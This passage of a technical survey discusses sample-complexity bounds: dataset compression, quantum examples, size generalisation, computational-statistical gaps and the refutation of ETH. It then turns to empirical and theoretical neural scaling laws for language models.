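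Wang and colleagues' own method needs no knowledge of the true rule. The training loss is an average over records, so the records can be grouped into small clusters of similar ones. Within a cluster, a smooth loss is nearly a polynomial, whose total depends only on the cluster's averages, its averages of squares and products, and so on up to some order j. Tchakaloff proved in 1957 that a few of the records, suitably weighted, reproduce all these averages exactly. With three numbers per record and j = 6, at most 84 records are enough, however many the cluster contained. The algorithm replaces each cluster in turn with such a weighted subset.

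If each record consists of k numbers, n records shrink to about (log n)^k weighted ones with almost no change in the loss. Write n' for the number kept. Then log n is about n'^(1/k), and an error that falls like n^-b becomes

e^(−b·n'^(1/k))

as a function of n', up to constants in the exponent. This is a stretched exponential, which falls faster than any power of n'. Wang and colleagues also prove that some datasets allow no stronger compression than this.

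In one of their tests, a network learned a function of two inputs from noisy outputs. They compressed 10,000 records to 1,000 weighted ones, and the test error during training stayed close to that of the full dataset, while 1,000 records picked at random gave clearly higher error. In another test, they compressed n records to about 16√n, and the fitted exponent roughly doubled. This is expected if compression barely raised the error, because the error was then nearly the same as with all n records, but the number of records used for training grew only as √n.

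The algorithm takes all n labelled records as input, so the error still falls like n^-b in the number of records the hospital collects, and a minimax bound for n random examples still applies. The hospital saves only the computation of training repeatedly on the full set, and even that saving is hard to get when records are complicated. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that language data have about ten effective dimensions. With k = 10, their error bound guarantees a saving only at order 20 or higher, where each cluster needs more than 30 million records. Their experiments did better than the bound, but with far fewer dimensions.

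*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) treats the training set as a compressed message about the true distribution, with the sampling strategy as the encoder and the learner as the decoder. It derives lower bounds on the number of examples that a given learning algorithm needs under the best possible sampling strategy, random, active or otherwise. These bounds complement the minimax ones, which cover every learner but only random data. Sugiyama and Uchida's bounds include only the examples that reach the learner, not the work of finding them.

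### Quantum examples

A quantum example is a physical state that combines every possible labelled patient, each with an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability. Measuring the state yields one ordinary random example, so a learner with quantum examples can always do at least as well as one with the same number of ordinary examples. A quantum computer can also process many copies of the state together before measuring them.

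Arunachalam and de Wolf proved that, in the worst case, quantum examples reduce the number of examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor. For a class of VC dimension d, a quantum learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε copies of the example state if some rule in the class is perfect and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, the same as for ordinary examples. *Advantage of Sample Complexity in Quantum PAC Learning Requires Inverse Access to State-Preparation Unitaries* (2026) points out that these lower bounds hold even if the learner has to succeed only on distributions over one fixed set of d shattered points. The agnostic bound also covers learners that return rules from outside the class.

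The rare reading shows why the gain is so small. If 1% of patients have it, the quantum states for its two possible labels overlap by 0.99, and n copies overlap by 0.99^n, which is also the probability that n ordinary records miss the reading. With 100 ordinary records, the best guess is wrong 18% of the time. The best possible measurement on two states with overlap F errs with probability ½(1 − √(1 − F²)), which is 3.5% for 100 quantum copies. The error is lower, but the number of copies needed is still inversely proportional to the fraction of patients with the reading. For the biased coins, the overlap per copy is √(1 − 4e²), so the learner still needs on the order of 1/e² copies.

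According to the title of the 2026 paper, the learner needs inverse access to gain more than a constant factor, meaning it must be able to run the state-preparation process both forwards and backwards. This is a reasonable requirement for a quantum device whose design the experimenter controls, but nobody has such a process for patients.

### Tests that differ from training

If 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's patients has the unusual reading, it adds about 0.018 percentage points to the expected error after 1,000 records, as before. Suppose the hospital lends its classifier to a clinic where half the patients have the reading. There is a 37% chance that the training records contain no example of it, so the expected error at the clinic is about 9%, 500 times as high. More training records help, but the number needed depends on how rare the reading was in training, not on how common it is at the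 clinic.

Test inputs can also differ from training inputs in size, which is a gentler change. A hospital might learn a rule from small wards that uses the network of contacts between patients to predict how far an infection will spread, and then want to apply it to large wards. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) proves minimax rates for such problems, for lists of m elements with r numbers each and for networks with m nodes.

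The true rule is written as a weighted sum of patterns, such as the average of some feature over a list or the frequency of a small subnetwork. Each pattern has the same meaning at every input size, so the learner estimates the weights at one size and reuses them at another. Each pattern also has an order, which measures the complexity of the interaction it describes. Polynomial source decay means patterns above order j contribute at most about j^-τ to the squared error.

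As in kernel regression, the learner should include patterns up to the order j at which their number divided by n equals j^-τ. At a fixed size, the number of patterns grows like a power of j. Across all sizes, it grows like e^(C·j^(r/(r+1))) for lists, where C depends on r, and like e^(j·log j) for networks.

| | One fixed size m | One guarantee for all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | n^(−τ/(τ + rm)) | (log n)^(−τ(r+1)/r) |
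| Networks | n^(−τ/(τ + rm²)) | (log n / log log n)^(−τ) |

So under the same source condition, a polynomial number of examples is enough at a fixed size, but a guarantee over all sizes requires an exponential number. With r = 1 and τ = 1, and ignoring constants, the squared error for lists is 1/(log n)². Halving the hospital's squared error at 10,000 records takes about 450,000 records, and halving it again takes 100 million. The lower bounds hold for every learner and every way of transferring a rule from one size to another.

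Tahmasebi and Weber assume that the true weights are identical at all sizes and that transfer preserves distances between rules. The error at every larger size therefore equals the error at the training size, and for any one training size the power law carries over in full. This means the exponential sample requirement in their size generalization bound doesn't come from moving to larger objects. The logarithm appears because a single rate has to cover every training size, and the worst size may grow with n, much as the worst distribution can change with n in the earlier minimax bounds.

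Error also falls slowly under the power law at a fixed size. For lists of 20 single numbers and τ = 1, the exponent is 1/21. Up to order 20, these lists have exactly the same 2,714 patterns as longer lists. A learner has little reason to go beyond that order before it has roughly 50,000 records, so until then learning from lists of 20 is the same problem as learning from longer ones.

A stronger condition closes the gap. If patterns above order j contribute at most e^(−a·j^ν) for some a > 0, with ν above r/(r + 1) for lists and above 1 for networks, the error falls almost like 1/n across all sizes. Local features of networks and smooth, bell-shaped kernels lead to this kind of decay. The result also assumes that the weights are the same at every size, which may not be true of real wards. If infections spread in large wards by routes that small ones lack, part of the error on large wards will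 remain however many small wards the hospital has studied.

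## Learners with limited computing time

The learners in the earlier sections have unlimited computing time. A hospital needs a learner that finishes in a reasonable time, and such a learner can require far more records than the statistical bound.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012), in *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, describe a curve that shows, for a given class and excess error ε, the shortest running time that achieves ε on every distribution as a function of the number of records. The statistical bounds determine only where the curve begins, because with too few records no amount of time is enough. A *computational-statistical gap* is a range of sample sizes where some slow learner succeeds but every fast one fails. "Fast" usually means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the problem size.

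Such gaps need a different kind of proof from the earlier ones, which show that the records don't contain the answer. Here the records contain it, but finding it is hard. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find the best-fitting rule in any class whose rules are short and easy to check, and most gaps would vanish. A complete proof of one of these gaps would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

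### Ten items out of a thousand

Suppose each record lists p yes/no items, and a patient needs treatment exactly when an odd number of k particular items are "yes". The learner knows k but not which items count. No disease behaves like this, but this problem, called sparse parity, shows the gap clearly.

With p = 1,000 and k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible rules. Each label carries at most one bit, so no learner can identify the right rule with certainty from fewer than 78 records. If every item is a fair coin toss, a wrong rule matches each label half the time, and after 85 records the chance that any wrong rule still fits them all is below 1%. In general, about k·log₂ p records are enough.

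A learner that has identified only nine of the ten items predicts no better than chance. This makes the rule hard to find, because the learner can't build it up one item at a time.

More records make the search faster. Each item has an unknown that is 1 if the item counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each record is then an equation in 1,000 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve 1,007 such equations in about a second. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio found a way to use fewer records. The learner picks 501 items at random and tries to solve the equations in those 501 unknowns alone. About once in 1,000 tries, the selection includes all ten relevant items and the equations have a solution. If any relevant item is missing, they almost certainly have no solution, and the learner tries another selection.

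With 85 records, a learner can still avoid trying every rule by listing the parities of all sets of five items and looking for two that together produce the labels.

| Method | Records | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Try every set of ten items | 85 | 8 million years |
| List all sets of five and match them in pairs | 85 | a few hours, with about 90 terabytes of memory |
| Solve equations for random selections of 501 items | 520 | about 10 minutes |
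| Solve equations for all 1,000 items | 1,007 | about a second |

The times in the first two rows grow like p^k and p^(k/2), so they soon become impractical as k increases, while the last row doesn't depend on k.

### The same problem with wrong labels

Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. This changes little statistically. Each label still carries about 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least 147 records. With 263 records, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is the right one with 99% probability.

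The fast method, however, fails because it solves the equations by adding them together, which accumulates their errors. The sum of t noisy equations is correct with probability ½ + ½·0.8^t, which is 55% for ten equations. For the several hundred that the method adds, the probability differs from ½ by less than 10^-40.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to add fewer equations. Their learner collects enough records to find pairs that agree on a whole block of items, and adding such a pair removes the block in one step. It handles parities of any number of items, but needs 2^O(p/log p) records and about as many steps. For p = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is around 2^100. For sparse parities, the number of steps in all known methods grows like p raised to a constant multiple of k. The assumption that no polynomial-time learner exists for general parities is called learning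 parity with noise, and cryptographers also use it.

### A gap that leaves the exponent alone

More natural classes can also have gaps. Suppose a patient needs treatment if they meet every condition on at least one of three lists, where each condition concerns one of d yes/no items. About d/ε records are enough to determine such a rule to within an error of ε. But finding three lists that fit the records takes more than polynomial time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers believe.

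Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a way round this, due to Pitt and Valiant. A patient satisfies the rule exactly when, for every way of picking one condition from each list, at least one of the three picked conditions holds. So the learner creates a new item for every triple of conditions, and the rule becomes a single list of triples that must all hold. The learner starts with every triple and crosses out those that some treated patient fails. This is fast, but the larger class needs on the order of d³/ε records. For d = 20, and ignoring constants, that is 400 times as many as the original class needs.

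Both counts grow like 1/ε, so the rate exponent is 1 for both the slow and the fast learner. Limiting computing time increases only the constant in the power law, by a factor of d². No one knows whether this increase is necessary. A different fast learner might need only d/ε records if it returns some other kind of rule, and the crossing-out method may need fewer than d³/ε.

### Bounds for a whole family of algorithms

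No one knows how to prove these bounds for all fast algorithms, so researchers prove them for broad families. Michael Kearns introduced one such family, *statistical-query* learners, in the 1990s. These learners can request only averages over the data, such as the share of treated patients among those with item 7, and not individual records. Each answer may be off by up to τ. Gradient descent on large batches works roughly this way because it uses only average gradients. Chance alone moves an average over n records by about 1/√n, so an error of τ corresponds to a sample of about 1/τ² records.

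Such learners fail on sparse parity because any two different parities are uncorrelated when the items are coin tosses. As a result, at most 1/τ² parities can change a query's answer by more than τ. If the learner always receives the answer it would get with random labels, each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With a million records, τ is 0.001, and eliminating 2.6 × 10^23 candidates takes about 2.6 × 10^17 queries. With a trillion records, it still takes about 2.6 × 10^11.

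This proof needs no unproved assumption, but the family of statistical-query methods excludes an important method: solving equations, which takes a second on the noiseless problem. The bound is more convincing with noisy labels, where solving equations fails.

The *low-degree* method covers a different family of learners, which must tell real data from data whose labels are coin tosses. The learner may use any polynomial of degree at most D in the items and labels. The problem is hard at degree D if the average of every such polynomial differs between the two cases by less than the polynomial's random fluctuation. For sparse parity, every polynomial of degree up to k has exactly the same average in both cases, because the signal appears only in products of all k items and the label. A polynomial of degree D in N variables has about N^D terms, so the degree serves as a measure of running time.

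Conclusions about other algorithms depend on a conjecture. Samuel Hopkins proposed that, for suitably symmetric problems with noise, if polynomials of degree D fail, so does every algorithm that runs in about N^D steps. In 2025 Rares-Darius Buhai, Jun-Ting Hsieh, Aayush Jain and Pravesh Kothari disproved this. They hid a pattern in a random network of N nodes so that all polynomials up to degree N^(1−O(ε)) fail, where ε is the noise rate, and then found the pattern in N^O(log N) steps. Their algorithm uses methods for decoding error-correcting codes, so this is another case where an algebraic method succeeded because the bound didn't cover it. The algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, so it doesn't refute the weaker conjecture that failure at somewhat more than logarithmic degree rules out every polynomial-time algorithm.

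### Reductions from problems assumed hard

The alternative is to show that a fast learner could solve another problem that researchers believe is hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this with a one-way permutation P, which scrambles n-bit strings in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In their hard case, every record contains the same scrambled string P(x) and a random selection of bit positions. The label is the parity of the selected bits of x.

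A slow learner can try all 2^n strings to recover x, and it needs only about 1/ε² records for excess error ε on any distribution. A fast learner with about n/ε² records can treat the labels as equations and predict new ones without finding x. Between these sample sizes there is a range where fast learning is impossible. If a fast learner needed only log₂ n records, which is ten for n = 1,000, a code breaker who knows only P(x) could make up ten selections and guess their labels. All ten guesses would be right once in 1,024 attempts on average. The learner would then have genuine training data and could predict other parities of x, from which x can be recovered by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin, so P would not be one-way. The argument fails for n records because the chance of guessing all the labels is only 2^-n.

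In 2013, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used random logical formulas instead of cryptography. They turn each clause of a formula into a labelled example, so a way of satisfying most clauses becomes a rule that fits most examples. If the formula is random, the labels are in effect coin tosses, and a learner that sees only some of them can't predict the rest. The learner's success or failure therefore shows whether the formula has such a solution. They applied this to halfspaces on inputs with n entries, only three of them non-zero. A slow learner needs only about n/ε² examples. A fast learner needs more if no fast algorithm can certify that random formulas with three variables per clause are unsatisfiable, and they gave a fast learner that uses about n²/ε², up to logarithms. Here too the exponent of ε is the same for both learners. According to *Learning, Compression, and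 Meta-Complexity* (2026), Kothari and Livni later showed that a refutation problem of this kind characterises agnostic learning on the same distribution of inputs.

Other reductions start from *planted clique*, the problem of finding a hidden group whose members all know each other in an otherwise random network. With 10,000 people, exhaustive search can find a group of about 30, while known fast methods need a group of about 100. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet applied planted clique to the problem of detecting a direction of high variance that involves only k of p measurements. Exhaustive search needs about k·log p records, but fast methods need about k² if planted clique is hard. For k = 100 and p = 10,000, that is roughly 900 records for exhaustive search and 10,000 for fast methods.

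These results depend on assumptions that could turn out to be false. A second paper by Daniely and his co-authors relied on a broader assumption about random formulas, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted in 2015. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then recovered the paper's main results, including that rules made of many lists are hard to learn, from a narrower assumption.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

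The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions, was refuted in October 2026. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula with three variables per clause, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic published another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core an internal Claude model found without human input.

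The OpenAI algorithm improves on exhaustive search by far too little to be useful in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Its running time is also far from polynomial, so it doesn't contradict the assumptions about random formulas, planted clique, one-way permutations and learning parity with noise, which exclude only polynomial-time algorithms.

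Two results in learning theory rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for randomised algorithms. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2017 that if a class is written out as a table with N entries, even approximating its VC dimension takes about N^(log N) steps, close to the number exhaustive search needs. Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan later showed that a proper learner can't learn decision trees of size s over N items in time N^(log log s), up to smaller factors.

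The older Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 may replace ETH. It rules out algorithms for general satisfiability that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for every ε > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. The bound on VC dimension should be one of them, with N^((log N)^(1−ε)) in place of N^(log N). The bound for decision trees is less likely to carry over, because its exponent consists almost entirely of logarithmic factors, which the new framework is too coarse to capture.

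A different assumption now gives a stronger result for decision trees. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) studies juntas, which are rules that depend on only κ of N items. With unlimited computing time, about (2^κ + κ·log N)/ε records are enough to learn one. Under the paper's assumption, however, no polynomial-time learner exists once κ grows faster than log log N · log log log N, even if the learner may return any kind of rule. Exhaustive search takes N^O(κ) steps, and for κ up to order log N the proof rules out anything faster than roughly N^(κ/(log κ · log log N)). Any such rule can be written as a decision tree of size 2^κ, so trees of that size are at least as hard to learn.

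The assumption is that *learning with errors*, or LWE, takes exponential time. LWE resembles noisy parity, but the unknowns are n whole numbers and the arithmetic is modulo a larger number. Unlike the assumptions about polynomial time, this one fails if someone finds even a slightly subexponential algorithm, so the refutation of ETH could in principle threaten it. It does so for *structured* LWE, where the equations follow a regular pattern and fit into a short formula. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, derives such an attack with the help of ChatGPT, though it would be useful only at astronomical input sizes. Without the pattern, a formula for n equations in n unknowns needs on the order of n² variables, and a slightly subexponential algorithm on n² variables is much slower than an exponential one on n.

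A group of cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's separate work on the geometric lattice problems that underlie LWE in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found a much faster quantum attack on some structured versions but no improved attack, classical or quantum, on the mainstream unstructured systems.

| Learning result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
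|---|---|---|
| Approximating the VC dimension of a listed class | ETH | Assumption false, slightly weaker bound likely survives |
| Proper learning of decision trees | ETH | Assumption false, no replacement for this exact bound |
| Halfspaces on inputs with three non-zero entries | Random formulas are hard to refute | Not affected |
| Sparse directions of high variance | Planted clique | Not affected |
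| Juntas, and decision trees with any output | Unstructured LWE takes exponential time | No known attack |

The table omits the statistical-query bound for sparse parity because that bound needs no hardness assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make such unconditional bounds more important, and proves some for another restricted family, circuits with a fixed number of layers.

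## Measured learning curves of neural networks

No theorem gives the learning curve of a large neural network on real text or photographs, so researchers measure it and fit a formula, as Cortes and colleagues did for handwritten digits. The formula is usually a power of the sample size, sometimes plus a constant. The fitted curve describes only the networks tested and is not a lower bound.

### Exponents in four domains

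Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. For every subset they searched for the network size with the lowest error on held-out data, so the networks grew with the sample. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

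| Task | Measure of error | Rate exponent b | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Classifying photographs | First guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
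| Classifying photographs | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Classifying photographs | First five guesses wrong | 0.488 | 4 times |

(Cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Tokens are words or pieces of words.)

Hestness and colleagues found that the exponent usually lies between 0.07 and 0.35, so halving the error takes between 7 and 20,000 times as much data. Their fits have no constant term, so these exponents describe the total error. If part of the error is irreducible, the excess error falls faster than the fitted exponent implies.

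They fitted a constant only for translation networks of a fixed size. With the constant included, the exponent was 0.36 for a network with 17 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 0.30 for one with 48 million, compared with 0.128 for networks that grew with the data. They interpret the constant as the error of a network that has used up its capacity, which makes it a property of the network and not of the German language.

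Hestness and colleagues understood learning theory to predict exponents of ½ or 1, and they called the smaller ones unexplained. Stone's rate for smooth functions allows smaller exponents. With s = 1, its exponent is 0.067 for a function of 28 variables. But nobody knows how many variables the next word depends on in this sense, so the match alone doesn't explain the measured exponent.

### Two laws for language models

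In 2020 Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI fitted the cross-entropy of language models with M parameters and n training tokens to

loss = ((M₀/M)^(a/b) + n₀/n)^b

where M₀, n₀, a and b are fitted numbers. With unlimited parameters and text, this loss goes to zero. Hoffmann and co-authors (2022), whose paper is known for the language model Chinchilla, used a sum with a constant instead:

loss = E + A·M^-a + B·n^-b

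Their estimates included a = 0.34, b = 0.28 and A = 406.4.

The two laws led to different advice on how to use a computing budget. Kaplan's group recommended putting most of any increase into larger models, with M growing as the 0.73 power of the budget and n as the 0.27 power. Hoffmann's group recommended that both grow as the square root of the budget. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced much of this disagreement with transformers of only two layers. When they counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, M and n grew almost equally. When they left them out, the exponents were 0.74 and 0.39.

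Several groups have since re-estimated Hoffmann's law from the published results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives A = 482 with a standard error of 125, and rejects the original parameter values as a description of the reconstructed data with a p-value below 10^-51. More decimal places in b improve the fit a great deal. On the same data, Barkeshli and colleagues obtained

loss = 1.82 + 478·M^-0.347 + 2,144·n^-0.367

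Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text if b = 0.28 and 6.6 times as much if b = 0.367. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the new fit has a constant of 1.82, a model-size term of 0.16 and a data term of 0.08. The constant is almost nine tenths of the loss, and doubling the text lowers the loss by only 0.02.

The advice on budgets has held up better than the individual numbers. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a fit to 115 points read directly from Hoffmann's published figure. The best model size again grew as the square root of the budget, but the confidence interval for the exponent was 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width originally reported. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately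 distorted the parameter counts in the data and found that the main recommendations still held despite sizeable errors.

### Different curves through the same points

Suppose a language model has a loss of 4.00 after a million words of training text and 2.96 after 100 million. A researcher who doesn't know the constant can draw many curves through these two points. The table shows three of them.

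| Constant | Exponent b | Loss at 1 million | Loss at 10 million | Loss at 100 million | Data to reach a loss of 2, starting from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 2.96 | 39,000 times |
| 1 | 0.093 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 2.96 | 140,000 times |
| 2 | 0.160 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 2.96 | never |

The first two curves differ by at most 0.5% over the measured range. The translation fits of Hestness and colleagues had errors of up to 0.6%, so measurements of that quality couldn't distinguish the two curves.

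Fits to real data can also leave the exponent uncertain. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples. Curves made of a constant plus a decaying power of the sample size fitted its errors almost equally well with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but an exponent of 0.40 gave the most accurate predictions of the errors measured at one to two billion examples. Halving the error above the constant takes 18 times the data at an exponent of 0.24 and 5.7 times at 0.40.

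For a network that sorts particle collisions into 210 classes, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a data exponent of only 0.059 and a constant close to zero. The constant could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 without visibly changing the fit. The true floor must be above zero because the classes overlap, and a higher constant would come with a larger exponent. A model of single-cell biology has a much clearer data exponent, 0.57, with a constant of 2.90. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) attributes this to a corpus of about 200 million cells, since the data term is too flat over a narrow range of sample sizes to determine its exponent.

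Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far equally good fits can diverge. The usual fitting program starts from many initial guesses and keeps the best result, without showing whether a better one exists. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, computes the smallest fitting error that any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes where that error is too high. This proves how close a given fit is to the best possible one. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best fitting error implied computing budgets that differed 75-fold for the same loss when extrapolated far beyond the measured range. On four published datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the usual program's result gave budgets 14 to 146 times apart. Some of that spread arose because the program's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

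Leaving out the constant term makes the fitted exponent too small. For six Pythia models, a public family of language models trained on the same text, Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting it almost halved the exponent for model size. A power law plus a constant also curves on a log-log plot, where a pure power law is a straight line.

Other formulas may fit better still. Barkeshli and colleagues gave each model size in Hoffmann's data its own constant and exponent, which cut the squared fitting error to one sixth of its previous value. Extra parameters always help a fit, but the fitted data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, which a single b can't represent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a curve that starts near random guessing and becomes a power law only for large samples. They tested it on a linear classifier whose training labels were wrong 20% of the time, so they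 knew the error floor. The ordinary constant-plus-power formula recovered the true curve only after they discarded the small samples.

### Entropy of the data or limit of the method

Cross-entropy has an exact decomposition, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses to define the true floor:

loss = entropy of the answer given the input + average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones

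The KL divergence is never negative, so the entropy is the lowest loss any predictor can have, and it is analogous to the Bayes error. The fitted constant E equals the entropy only if the KL term would vanish as network size and sample size grow without limit.

A measured loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, when the models see at most 512 bytes of context. The lowest loss among them was 0.638, from Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, which is 0.089 above the floor if the extrapolation is right and 0.044 above it if Kimi-K2-Base is already at the floor, so the choice of floor changes the apparent room for improvement by a factor of two.

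The floor also depends on the model's input. Barkeshli and colleagues used small transformers with 50 tokens of context to estimate an entropy of 3.18 per token for educational web text. For similar networks with 100 tokens of context, a different fitting formula gave a constant of 2.80. More context reduces uncertainty about the next token, although part of the difference may come from the fitting. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites a particle-physics fit in which the constant depended on how the input represented the collisions.

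A network's design can raise the constant above the entropy, just as a poor class of rules raises L* above the Bayes error. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind, which assumes that a model must learn many separate tasks. If the architecture can't express some of them, the coefficients of the power law change, and the constant may also rise.

A fitted error curve sometimes needs a constant term even when the error could in principle reach zero. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity in terms of a few active features, and a large enough one could reproduce that activity perfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) nevertheless reports that the fit was clearly worse without a constant. A possible reason is that part of the activity has almost no structure. On pure noise, the error fell as a power of autoencoder size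 with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on real activity. A term with exponent 0.04 shrinks by only 17% when the size grows a hundredfold, so it looks like a constant over a limited range.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) supports formulas whose limit can be close to zero, on the grounds that a long enough passage occurs only once in any finite collection of text, so it has only one continuation and no entropy remains. This argument applies to predicting the collection itself, but new text can continue the same passage differently, and a learner's risk on new text includes that uncertainty.

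### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the data exponent from two properties of a text. One is how quickly context reduces uncertainty. If H_k is the entropy of the next token given the k tokens before it, they assume that

H_k − H_∞ is of order k^-γ

The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance k between them, which they assume is of order k^-β.

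A sample of n tokens contains chance correlations of order 1/√n. A real correlation at distance k stands out only if k^-β is larger than this, so the greatest usable distance is of order n^(1/(2β)). Suppose the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its excess loss is then that of a reader who sees only that many tokens, which is the distance raised to the power −γ. This gives

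b = γ/(2β)

| Text | γ | β | Predicted b | Data to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 140 times |

With ten times as many stories, the usable distance grows 3.7 times and the excess loss falls by about a third.

To test the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers of two standard designs from scratch on samples of different sizes. Exponents fitted to the measured curves matched the prediction within the uncertainty, across all eight sample sizes on WikiText and as many as ten of the twelve smallest on TinyStories. The team also measured the loss separately for each amount of context, and these curves nearly coincided when rescaled using γ and β. A check at distances of up to 12 tokens also supported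 the assumption that networks learn quickly within the usable distance.

In these experiments the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. On WikiText, the correlations follow the fitted power law only up to about 32 tokens. Companies now train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000. The estimate of γ also comes from the losses of trained networks, because long passages are too rare to count, so it isn't fully independent of the learning curves it helps to predict. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained consistent values of γ with other kinds of model, including one that isn't a neural network.

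Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, assume that the k-th most common pattern has a probability proportional to k^-α, and that a model learns a pattern once it has appeared in the data. Then b = (α − 1)/α, which is the exponent of Hutter's memorising learner in different notation. The exponent stays the same if a pattern must appear several times before the model learns it. An exponent of 1/3 corresponds to α = 1.5. Because the patterns are abstract units of learning, their frequencies are much harder to measure than correlations between words.

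### One exponent for all text

In June 2026 Liu and Gore, in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), argued that the exponents of today's language models don't depend on such details of the data. In their account, b is 1/3 because of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more certain, the corrections that each training step makes shrink, and the loss falls like the cube root of training time. Limited width (the number of values that represent each token) adds an error proportional to 1/width, and a limited number of layers adds one proportional to 1/depth. A transformer has about 12 · width² · depth parameters, so at the best proportions both errors fall like M^(−1/3). The law becomes

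loss = E + A·M^(−1/3) + B·n^(−1/3)

where only E, A and B depend on the data and the architecture.

When Liu and Gore let the data exponent vary, they obtained 0.34 ± 0.01 on Hoffmann's data and 0.349 ± 0.009 on data from Farseer, another family of language models. They first removed 10 of 245 runs and 80 of 404, respectively, as insufficiently trained, choosing these numbers to make the estimates as precise as possible. Their constants are 1.76 to 1.79 for Hoffmann's data, depending on the formula, and 1.54 for Farseer. With the exponents fixed at 1/3, doubling B, the coefficient of the data term, means that eight times as much text is needed to keep that term the same. They estimated B at about 1,080 for Hoffmann's models and 2,180 for Pythia.

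Liu and Gore acknowledge that the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from Cagnetta and colleagues match the early part of language-model training. They suggest that the statistics of the text matter while predictions are still vague, and that the cube-root law takes over once predictions become sharp. This would reconcile the two theories, but the evidence for each comes from a different range of sizes, and neither group has followed one set of models through the change.

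The cube-root law relates loss to training steps. It also applies to sample size only because language models usually see each text once, so steps and tokens grow together. Liu and Gore therefore expect that repeating old text could lower the loss further. If they are right, b = 1/3 describes what a model learns in one pass through the data, not how much information the data contains, much like the exponent of single-pass SGD on hard regression problems.

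### Is the exponent a property of the data?

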